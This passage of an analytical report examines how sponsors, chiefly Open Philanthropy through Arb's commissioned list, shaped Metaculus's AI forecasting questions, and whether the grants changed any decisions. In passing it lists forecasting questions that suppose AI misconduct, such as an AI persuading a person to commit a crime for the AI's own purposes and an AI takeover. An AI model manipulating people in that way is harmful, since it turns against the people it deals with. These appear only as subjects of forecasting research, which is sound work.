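| New laboratories | How many will become leaders within two years of their founding, by 2035? | 1 | The same before 2030 |
| OpenAI's promise to help a rival | Will OpenAI act on it by 2027, 2030, 2035 or 2045? | 1 | The same before 2026 and 2031 |

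Most of the changes made the questions easier to resolve. *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all*, a copy of the Metaculus question on another site, requires the company to cite safety reasons but counts a pause of any length, even one day. This avoids an argument about how long a serious pause lasts, but a funder might learn very little from a Yes.

*Will leading AI labs have their models evaluated for dangerous behavior* (will_aldred, 2024) had forecasts of 13% for Google DeepMind, 5% for Microsoft and 3% for xAI in September 2025, with 85 forecasters. The forecasts are probably this low because Arb's question counts only evaluations by a named evaluator, METR, the independent organisation that grew out of the Alignment Research Center's testing project. They don't necessarily mean that these companies' models would go almost untested, as a reader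 who saw only the title might conclude.

Some subjects rated one star for importance still appear on Metaculus, so the ratings did not fully determine which questions were asked. By mid-2026, the questions on new laboratories and safety teams each had 41 forecasters, according to Metaculus, although Arb considered the safety team question much more important.

Not every match shows the list's influence. Metaculus opened *Will OpenAI have triggered its 'Assist Clause' in order to support another* (2023) in April 2023, months before the list came out. In that clause of its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to assist it. *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider alignment* (2025) came a year after the series began and may also have a different origin. Its 25 forecasters expected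 about 30% of the experts to consider the techniques sufficient.

### What could not become a Metaculus question

Some of the questions that would have been most useful to a grantmaker were ones Metaculus could not have used as written. Arb repeatedly asked what money would achieve, such as how much $5 million of lobbying would raise the chance that the EU passes a law to slow AI, or how much $10 million of interpretability research would raise the chance that researchers can predict a model's misbehaviour from its internal workings. Funders face these choices, but nobody can observe both what happens if the money is spent and what happens if it isn't.

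Arb gave three stars to a question about the risk of extinction or permanent takeover from the first training run 10, 100 or up to 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's, and marked it as unresolvable. Arb, a contractor for Open Philanthropy, did not avoid subjects that could embarrass its funder. It gave the same rating and mark to a question about what share of AI safety researchers would say that Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI had done harm overall, though a later survey could answer that question if somebody paid for it. The question came from a section on mistakes by people worried about AI, including effective altruists, whose charitable movement is close to Open Philanthropy.

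Questions on automation were also difficult because they could take a lot of work to resolve. Arb defined the automated share of labour by how many fewer human hours it would take to produce the same kinds of output as in 2023. For comparison, it guessed that 95% of 1960's secretarial work had disappeared, because people now write their own emails. Arb warned that resolving such a question might take a small research project, while Metaculus generally wants an answer within about 15 minutes. The Labor Automation Tournament later relied on official employment figures, which are easier to look up but don't measure automation, because employment can rise in an occupation even when machines have taken over most of the old tasks.

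The preference for measurable questions comes at least as much from a forecasting site's rules as from its sponsors. In this case, the sponsor paid for a list that included many questions the site could not resolve.

In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, an essay written with early input from Yagudin, Sempere (2023) made the related argument that forecasts are most valuable when commissioned for a particular decision. A person thinking of founding a company, for example, could use estimates of how often start-ups succeed, how often their friends' companies have succeeded, and how likely each step of their plan is to work. Sempere wrote that AI forecasting had instead aimed at a "holistic understanding" of the field. The examples included three questions from the AI Progress Tournament, on the number of language-processing papers up to 2030, the share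 of software in US GDP and the price-performance of graphics cards.

Sempere suggested asking whether particular safety research agendas would succeed, whether funders would renew their support for safety organisations, and how Open Philanthropy would later judge its own grants. The Arb list has templates for such questions, including one on the probability that a named judge will, in hindsight, consider a research agenda to have been worth a $10 million investment in 2023. Sempere conceded that these might be worse forecasting questions, or at least "less Metaculus-like".

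If Open Philanthropy judged its own grants, forecasters would do best by predicting its opinions rather than the truth about the research. An independent panel would reduce this problem, though its members would probably come from the same small field.

### Other ways to shape the questions

A sponsor can name the subjects of the questions in a contract. Open Philanthropy's contract with Hypermind listed the same four themes as the AI Progress Tournament, including hardware and benchmarks. The grant came from a budget for the risks of advanced AI, but a forecaster could score well on these themes without considering whether AI would be safe. The contract does not show whether Open Philanthropy chose the themes or accepted a proposal from the forecasting companies.

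Sponsors can also influence questions less visibly, through paid staff. Metaculus began recruiting a team for AI forecasting in October 2022, and Aldred's username appears on questions about cloud computing, laboratory pauses and the EU's AI Act. Unlike most volunteers, an employee has time to write careful criteria, but one employee's view of a subject can then determine much of what thousands of users see. No public document links Aldred's salary to a particular grant.

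Partners sometimes bring finished questions, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy did for the chip tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute placed ten of its questions on the site in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), including whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. A partner that brings finished questions has more control than one that supplies only a theme, because it can also choose the definitions and deadlines.

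Prizes and publicity draw forecasters to certain questions, though they do not create questions. In July 2026, the Astral Codex Ten contest's question on an AI safety law had 820 forecasters, while an earlier question on federal AI regulation, outside the contest, had drawn 25. The prize pool explains only part of the difference, because the blog also sends its readers to the site. A larger crowd makes a forecast more credible, so a sponsor who pays for attention can make the forecasts on its chosen questions look more authoritative than the rest.

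Some people have roles at both Metaculus and its sponsors. Anthony Aguirre co-founded both Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which partnered with Metaculus on the AI Pathways workshop and funded Threshold 2030. FLI was campaigning for a pause in AI development at the time of the workshop, and one of the workshop's four scenarios was a world that had agreed to stop.

This overlap makes questions important to FLI more likely to reach Metaculus. It does not show that Aguirre or FLI altered a forecast. Some of the workshop's results, such as the low forecast chance of US limits on compute, were inconvenient for a group that wanted limits on AI.

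### What people ask without a sponsor

Metaculus users were asking about AI long before most of this money arrived. For example, isinlor and casens (2020) asked *When will self-driving taxis be available to Metaculus users*. The question has drawn 198 forecasters and 105 comments. In November 2025, the median forecast was October 2026 for any service and June 2027 for Tesla's.

Arb also included driverless taxis, and gave three stars to a question on when 3, 10 or 100 cities would have them, because it was a useful proxy and "fun for forecasters". Driverless cars were already a popular subject, but the commission put them to a new use, as evidence about the risk from AI. Arb gave one star to a question on fully self-driving cars, reasoning that if engineers cannot build a car that drives as well as a person in all circumstances, they probably cannot build an AI agent capable of destroying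 the world.

Users' interests overlap with sponsors' in other ways. In May 2020 AABoyles, who later won a prize in the AI essay contest, wrote a question that Metaculus filed under AI safety, law and the business of AI. But neither of these two question pages states whether the writer had any connection with Metaculus, and staff also post under usernames, so usernames don't reliably show who was paid.

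The questions differ most clearly in popularity. By mid-2026, about 1,700 people had forecast when a weak form of general AI would appear. That question had 608 comments, while the one on safety teams had 15. Without outside direction, forecasters prefer a dramatic question about AI to one about how a company is organised.

### Do sponsors choose better questions?

The case for sponsors is that they pay for questions that are important but not very entertaining. A policymaker might want to know whether leading laboratories will have safety teams, but whoever writes that question has to define "leading". A casual user would be unlikely to write a definition as detailed as Arb's, which counted any laboratory that had, in the past two years, completed a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest at the time.

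The same definition illustrates the case against. It equates leadership with compute, so a company with a superb small model might not count. It is also very inclusive, as Sempere acknowledged. If the largest run is Grok 4's, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, a laboratory needs only 5×10²⁴ FLOP to count as a leader, about a quarter of what GPT-4 used. If Metaculus kept this definition, a single minor developer without a safety team would have been enough for the question's Yes resolution in 2026. The result would then provide little evidence about the companies most people have in mind.

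Sponsors' views of what matters also influence the questions. Arb asked whether the US would declare that training on copyrighted text is not fair use, then asked how much such a law would lower the risk of an AI takeover by 2080. A newspaper or an authors' union would probably have asked about payments and lost income. The list does cover jobs, but Arb gave one star to the decline in job openings for translators and three to whether an AI would persuade a person to commit a crime for the AI's own purposes.

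Precise definitions can also leave out important differences. To avoid confusion over FLOP, Arb counted every arithmetic operation equally, whether the chip works with 64-digit binary numbers or 8-digit ones. Low-precision operations take far fewer resources, so a switch to them would look like a jump in computing power. Measuring computing in dollars is no simpler. Sempere gives the example of Inflection, an AI company that raised $1 billion from Nvidia and Microsoft and paid the money back to them for chips and data centres, so it is not obvious what that computing cost.

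Company promises are even harder to turn into forecasting questions. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts* describes an attempt to write a question on whether laboratories would break their safety commitments, but many of the commitments were too vague. DeepMind's framework, for instance, describes protections that "may" be applied to its models. Asking whether a company has a safety team is much easier than asking whether it has kept its word, though whether it has kept its word is arguably the better test of the company.

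The Forecasting Research Institute has compared deliberately chosen questions with popular ones. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find events that would change their minds about the risk from AI. The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 if each event happened and if it did not.

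A simple example shows how such estimates can rank questions. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 2%. Event A has a 10% chance of happening, and the risk would be 11% if it happened and 1% if it did not. These figures are consistent, because 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. Learning the answer would move the forecaster by an average of

0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 percentage points

Event B has a 50% chance of happening, and the extinction risk would be 2.1% or 1.9% depending on the outcome. Learning the outcome would change the forecaster's estimate by only 0.1 percentage points. Event A is far more informative about extinction, though B may prompt more debate because its outcome is uncertain.

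McCaslin and colleagues compared their interview-based questions with the AI questions that had attracted the most activity on two forecasting platforms. Among questions resolving in 2030, the average interview-based question was nine times as informative. This supports the sponsors' side, because it suggests popularity is a poor way to find useful questions. But the sample of eight is small, and the forecasters were predicting how they would change their minds, which people may not do well.

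The study measured how informative questions were about a single outcome, extinction. A question on graduate unemployment would score close to zero, however much it mattered to a college. A sponsor who has already decided what to worry about can therefore use the method to find good questions, but not to judge whether that worry is the right one. The results also depend on whom the researchers interview. People who are very concerned about AI tend to find questions about alignment most informative, while sceptics look for demonstrations of real harm.

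On balance, the sponsors' questions seem to have been a useful addition. Without them, Metaculus would have had more forecasts of when AGI will arrive and fewer of what companies and governments will do about it. But most of the sponsors discussed here share a concern with transformative AI, so another sponsor with the same concern would not add much variety to the questions.

### Disclosure and open proposals

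The easiest remedy is to state on each question who suggested it, who paid and who chose the wording. Metaculus does some of this. In its description of the Future of AI series, it thanks Arb's four researchers and links to their list but does not mention Open Philanthropy, so readers have to follow the link to learn who commissioned it. Metaculus could also show an author's employer next to their username when the employer has an interest in the question.

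Publishing the candidate questions along with the final ones would reveal more about sponsors' influence. Outsiders can compare the Arb list with the series only because Arb's full list is public, with its ratings and reasons. Most commissions publish nothing similar. A one-line reason for each rejection, such as "too costly to resolve", would show whether a sponsor had dropped questions because they were vague or because the answers might be unwelcome.

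Open proposals bring in subjects that a sponsor would not think of. Readers of Astral Codex Ten suggested all the questions for its 2026 contest, and Metaculus invited users to add to the AI 2027 series. But the people who respond are forecasters and blog readers, who don't represent everyone AI affects. A sponsor could instead pay a trade union, a publisher or a known critic to write a fifth of the questions. Interviews like those McCaslin and colleagues held could include people who disagree with the sponsor about which outcomes matter as well as how likely they are.

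For imprecise subjects, Sempere recommends combining several overlapping questions into one index, so that no single definition decides the result. The approach comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. An index of laboratory safety might include the size of safety teams, outside tests and published risk assessments. This costs more, and Sempere warns that forecasters can find a set of nearly identical questions dull.

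## Have the forecasts been worth what funders paid?

Open Philanthropy has published five awards to Metaculus, totaling almost $11.9 million. Only about 5% of that money was specifically for work on AI, and the rest supported the platform as a whole. There is no public example of a Metaculus forecast about AI changing a grant, a law or a research plan.

### The published awards

By November 2025, Open Philanthropy listed these awards and no later ones:

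| Date | Amount | What it paid for | Listed under |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $100,000 | Forecasts of machine learning | Forecasting |
| May 2022 | $5,500,000 | Platform and services | Forecasting |
| April 2023 | $3,000,000 | Platform | Forecasting |
| April 2024 | $2,750,000 | Platform | Forecasting |
| 2024 | $532,400 | Tournaments between language models and people | Potential Risks from Advanced AI |

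AI was also among the reasons for the platform grants, starting with the extreme risks that Open Philanthropy named in 2022. In 2023 it wanted more accurate forecasts in fields "such as artificial intelligence and biosecurity and pandemic preparedness", so that people working in them could make better decisions. It gave nearly the same reason in *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)*. By the funder's own standard, then, the forecasts had to be both accurate and used.

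According to Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Forecasting Tournaments*, the smaller 2024 award funded a test of AI rather than forecasts about AI. Counting it as AI funding brings the AI total to $632,400, compared with $11.25 million for the platform.

Other donors have given Metaculus general support. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists a recommended $750,000 grant to Metaculus from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The same round included about $2 million for the AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario, $572,000 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and $175,000 for the Foresight Institute. Metaculus has run questions based on the work of all three. None of these awards was for the questions, but they show how few donors support this field.

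### Why the cost of an AI forecast is unclear

Metaculus counts about 4.03 million predictions over 12 years, so Open Philanthropy has paid $2.95 per prediction. This number means very little because some of the predictions predate the platform grants, other donors and clients also paid, and most of Metaculus's subjects have nothing to do with AI.

Questions about AI and elections use the same software and staff, and there is no correct way to divide the bill. If AI accounts for 10% of the platform money, its total cost to Open Philanthropy is

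0.10 × $11.25 million + $0.63 million ≈ $1.8 million

If AI accounts for 40%, the cost is $5.1 million.

It is also unclear what to count as one forecast. If the 2019 contract paid only for the AI Progress Tournament, each of the 111 questions cost about $900. With 50 forecasters per question, that is $18 for each person's forecast, or less if every update counts separately. The number of entrants in the bot tournaments rose from 55 to 274 in two years. On a fixed budget, this would lower the cost per forecast by 80%, even if Metaculus learned nothing more about AI.

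A funder would learn more by asking how much the forecasts improved its decisions. Suppose a foundation plans to spend $500 million on AI and has paid $11.9 million for forecasts. If the forecasts influence a tenth of its spending, they have to make that $50 million about 24% more effective to cover their cost. If they influence half of its spending, a 5% improvement is enough. Nobody appears to have estimated how much spending Metaculus forecasts influence, or how much more effective they make it.

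### The end of the Forecasting Fund

In early 2026 Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund, which had supported platforms, research on forecasting methods, tournaments and projects to promote the use of forecasts. The fund granted $15.9 million in 2025, according to a comment on the essay *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, which appeared around the time of the closure.

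In its *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient Giving offered a total of $8 million to $10 million for AI tools that improve forecasting and reasoning, with applications due February 6. On February 25, while reviewing the applications, it added a notice that it was winding down the fund. It said it would still evaluate the proposals but expected to support fewer than it had announced.

The fund has been inactive since March 30. Coefficient Giving continues to make "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

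Coefficient Giving gave no reason in either notice. In its call for proposals, it had predicted that AI forecasters would soon match or outperform the best superforecasters at a much lower cost. That prediction might explain why it would lose interest in platforms for human forecasters, but not why it cut back a programme for AI forecasters. The closure is not evidence that Coefficient Giving considered its grants to Metaculus a failure.

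Forecasting projects about AI will probably now compete with other work on AI, such as technical safety research. One commenter on the essay thought this would make the grants more useful, because grantmakers would presumably judge them by the same criteria as the fund's other grants. Projects that don't fit one subject may find it harder to get money. QURI, a small group that develops estimation tools, has largely stopped its work. In a discussion of *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, a member of the group recalled that the FTX Future Fund and then the Forecasting Fund had been interested in this kind of work, but "both closed fairly quickly".

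### The argument for ending the funding

*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* criticizes all forecasting supported by effective altruists. Marcus, who wrote it, was once the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold. He estimates that effective altruists have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. Open Philanthropy's awards to Metaculus make up about 12% of that.

Marcus first complains that forecasting is a solution in search of a problem. He argues that its supporters, like blockchain enthusiasts, start with a tool they enjoy and then look for uses for it. One commenter disagreed, saying there were plenty of important questions on which they wanted better forecasts. But this commenter had also written questions on Metaculus, and the results had tended not to change their mind because too few people made forecasts.

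The user may have been too cautious. A researcher who works on forecasts of social science experiments told Marcus in a reply that five forecasts provide much of the benefit of a crowd, and ten provide more. Marcus thinks asking three smart people would be more useful than a crowd, but the researcher pointed out that this is also a kind of forecasting, and that research on combining opinions can improve it.

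Marcus also argues that so much money should have produced visible results by now. A grantmaker at the charity Founders Pledge objected that the period was much too short to judge. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute similarly said that most efforts to make forecasts directly useful to decision-makers began only in the last few years.

This defence is stronger for the institute, which was about three years old, than for Metaculus, which launched its first AI series in 2017. Many of Metaculus's AI questions are still open, but funders don't have to wait for them to resolve to find out whether anyone used the forecasts, because a forecast can affect a decision only before the outcome is known.

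Marcus compares forecasting with charitable work whose results are easy to see, such as freeing hens from cages and preventing malaria. The institute's chief executive thinks it is fairer to compare forecasting with public goods like Our World in Data, or with think tanks, whose benefits are spread over many readers and hard to trace. That seems right for Metaculus, since anyone can read most of its forecasts for free. This comparison lowers the standard of proof, but funders still need some evidence that people use the forecasts, and they could ask those users what they did with them.

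Some of Marcus's critics agree with him about where the money went. He argues that if forecasts were really valuable, funders would mostly pay forecasting teams to answer important questions, but they have paid for platforms and tools instead. A commenter from the Swift Centre, a company that sells forecasts to organisations, also thought that funders had spent too much on platforms and research. The commenter thought that nobody had properly funded the work of getting forecasts used in real decisions, and that people had then concluded forecasts were useless. The commenter would still give a few hundred thousand dollars to maintain sites like Metaculus as a public good. By comparison, Open Philanthropy's platform grants averaged $3.75 million.

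Marcus expected commercial prediction markets to pay for themselves without charity, but he acknowledged in the discussion that they work badly for useful questions many years ahead, partly because traders' money is tied up until a question resolves. Metaculus users don't stake money, so it can host questions about jobs in 2035 without this problem. This is a good reason to subsidise Metaculus, but only for questions that markets would not cover.

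Finally, Marcus suspects that effective altruists support forecasting because it is part of their culture. It is fun, and moving a forecast from 57% to 53% can feel like improving the world. The Founders Pledge grantmaker partly shared this suspicion and knew of no important institution that would act differently on a forecast of 63% than on one of 65%.

The same grantmaker still saw a benefit in the process. Founders Pledge had paid to start a forecasting practice at a security think tank, and almost everyone the grantmaker interviewed beforehand considered good forecasts a side effect and cared more about writing useful questions and bringing disagreements into the open. An institute that writes questions for Metaculus can get the same benefit, but it doesn't need a public site with thousands of forecasters for that.

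Some supporters value forecasting as a way to find talented people. Eli Lifland was a successful forecaster before he helped write AI 2027, and a lawyer with an excellent record on Metaculus later co-wrote a report on robot production for Epoch AI. Marcus doubts that forecasting caused such successes, since capable people tend to do well at several things. The lawyer's case is more convincing, because the Metaculus record gave them a way into a field where they had no credentials. But a few contests would be enough to find such people, so finding talent does not justify the cost of the whole platform.

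Most of the people in this dispute have an interest in it. The institute's chief executive and the Swift Centre's staff depend on demand for forecasts, as Marcus pointed out to people who work in the field. His criticism is somewhat more credible because he too could have gained status if people had come to see forecasting as useful.

### Has a forecast changed a decision?

*Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* proposes judging forecasts mainly by how actionable they are. To show that a forecast changed a decision, someone would have to identify the decision and explain what they would have done without the forecast. Citations and testimonials don't show this, because people can mention a forecast or be satisfied with it and still do what they had already planned.

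By this standard, the best public evidence comes from forecasts made outside Metaculus:

| Source of the forecasts | Reported effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| XPT tournament | Helped inspire a funding programme for AI benchmarks | The institute's account, and a citation by the funder |
| Good Judgment's superforecasters | Joe Carlsmith moved somewhat towards a lower estimate of AI risk | His own account |
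| Forecasting Research Institute | Informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models | The institute's account, with most details confidential |
| Swift Centre | Informed decisions at AI companies | A staff member's account |
| Metaculus, on AI | None documented | Published forecasts and reports |

The XPT forecasters expected AI to outgrow most existing benchmarks within a few years. Their forecasts suggested that progress on those benchmarks had little to do with why people disagreed about AI's impact. In a reply to *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, the institute's chief executive reported being told that these results played a role in Open Philanthropy's decision to seek better benchmarks.

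Open Philanthropy probably awarded the $532,400 to Metaculus through that programme. If so, the clearest case of a forecast influencing this funder led to a grant for Metaculus, although the forecast came from a different tournament. The case is only partial, since Open Philanthropy might have noticed anyway that tests were becoming too easy for models.

Metaculus promises clients better decisions. Its two published case studies, on American science budgets and Our World in Data, describe the forecasts but not what anyone did as a result. One forecaster in the AI Progress Tournament guessed that the tournament had significantly improved almost no important decisions.

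Metaculus forecasts have affected research in at least one small case. Ege Erdil's estimate of how long an AI takeoff would last changed when he used Metaculus's dates for AGI, but he was writing for a Metaculus essay contest.

Some effects of the forecasts are probably not public. *Powerful Predictions*, a survey of how AI forecasts are used, notes that policy work may rely on forecasts without making this clear. The Forecasting Research Institute says it cannot discuss much of its work for governments and AI companies. Confidentiality is a weaker explanation for the shortage of known effects from Metaculus's public AI projects, because many of its partners were think tanks and charities that publish their research and would have had little reason to hide a success.

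Sponsors could make this much easier to check by writing down in advance what they would do at different probabilities. Coefficient Giving already asks its grantmakers to predict the results of their grants, so recording which outside forecasts affected a grant would not be a large step.

### What newer sponsors want

In its last call for proposals before it closed the Forecasting Fund, Coefficient Giving asked for forecasts that could guide action, rather than a better platform. As an example of a forecast that doesn't, it described a candidate's chance of winning an election rising from 45% to 60%, which matters a great deal but doesn't help most people decide what to do. It preferred forecasts of what would follow from a particular policy, and tools that could break a vague question into measurable parts. It also wanted AI systems to explain their forecasts, because a good record alone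 often fails to convince decision-makers.

Anyone who wanted to fund another test of AI forecasters' accuracy had to show that it would improve on existing ones, including the Metaculus tournaments that Open Philanthropy had helped pay for.

Another part of the same organisation, the Abundance & Growth Fund, has bought forecasts the way Marcus recommends, by paying Pro Forecasters to answer specific questions, though these were about science budgets rather than AI. RAND's contest was mainly a way to find talented students, and the AI companies that donate credits get a public comparison of their models. The sponsors of the Labor Automation Tournament want information for workers, colleges and employers, a much wider audience than the AI risk specialists Open Philanthropy had in mind.

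New money for forecasting is more likely to come with a focus on AI. EA Funds is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and launching a Transformative AI Fund, which will mainly support technical safety and governance but also lists forecasting as an area it will fund. The new fund promises fast, early grants and accepts that some projects will fail, so it suits an experiment with a new forecasting tool better than the yearly costs of running a website.

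AI forecasters may also reduce what sponsors are willing to pay for human forecasts. Alexander complains that Metaculus and the prediction markets cover only a small sample of questions of general interest, whereas a client can ask a bot exactly what it wants to know. But sponsors still need to find out how far to trust the bot's answer, which requires clear questions and careful resolutions. Metaculus can supply both even if people make fewer of the forecasts.
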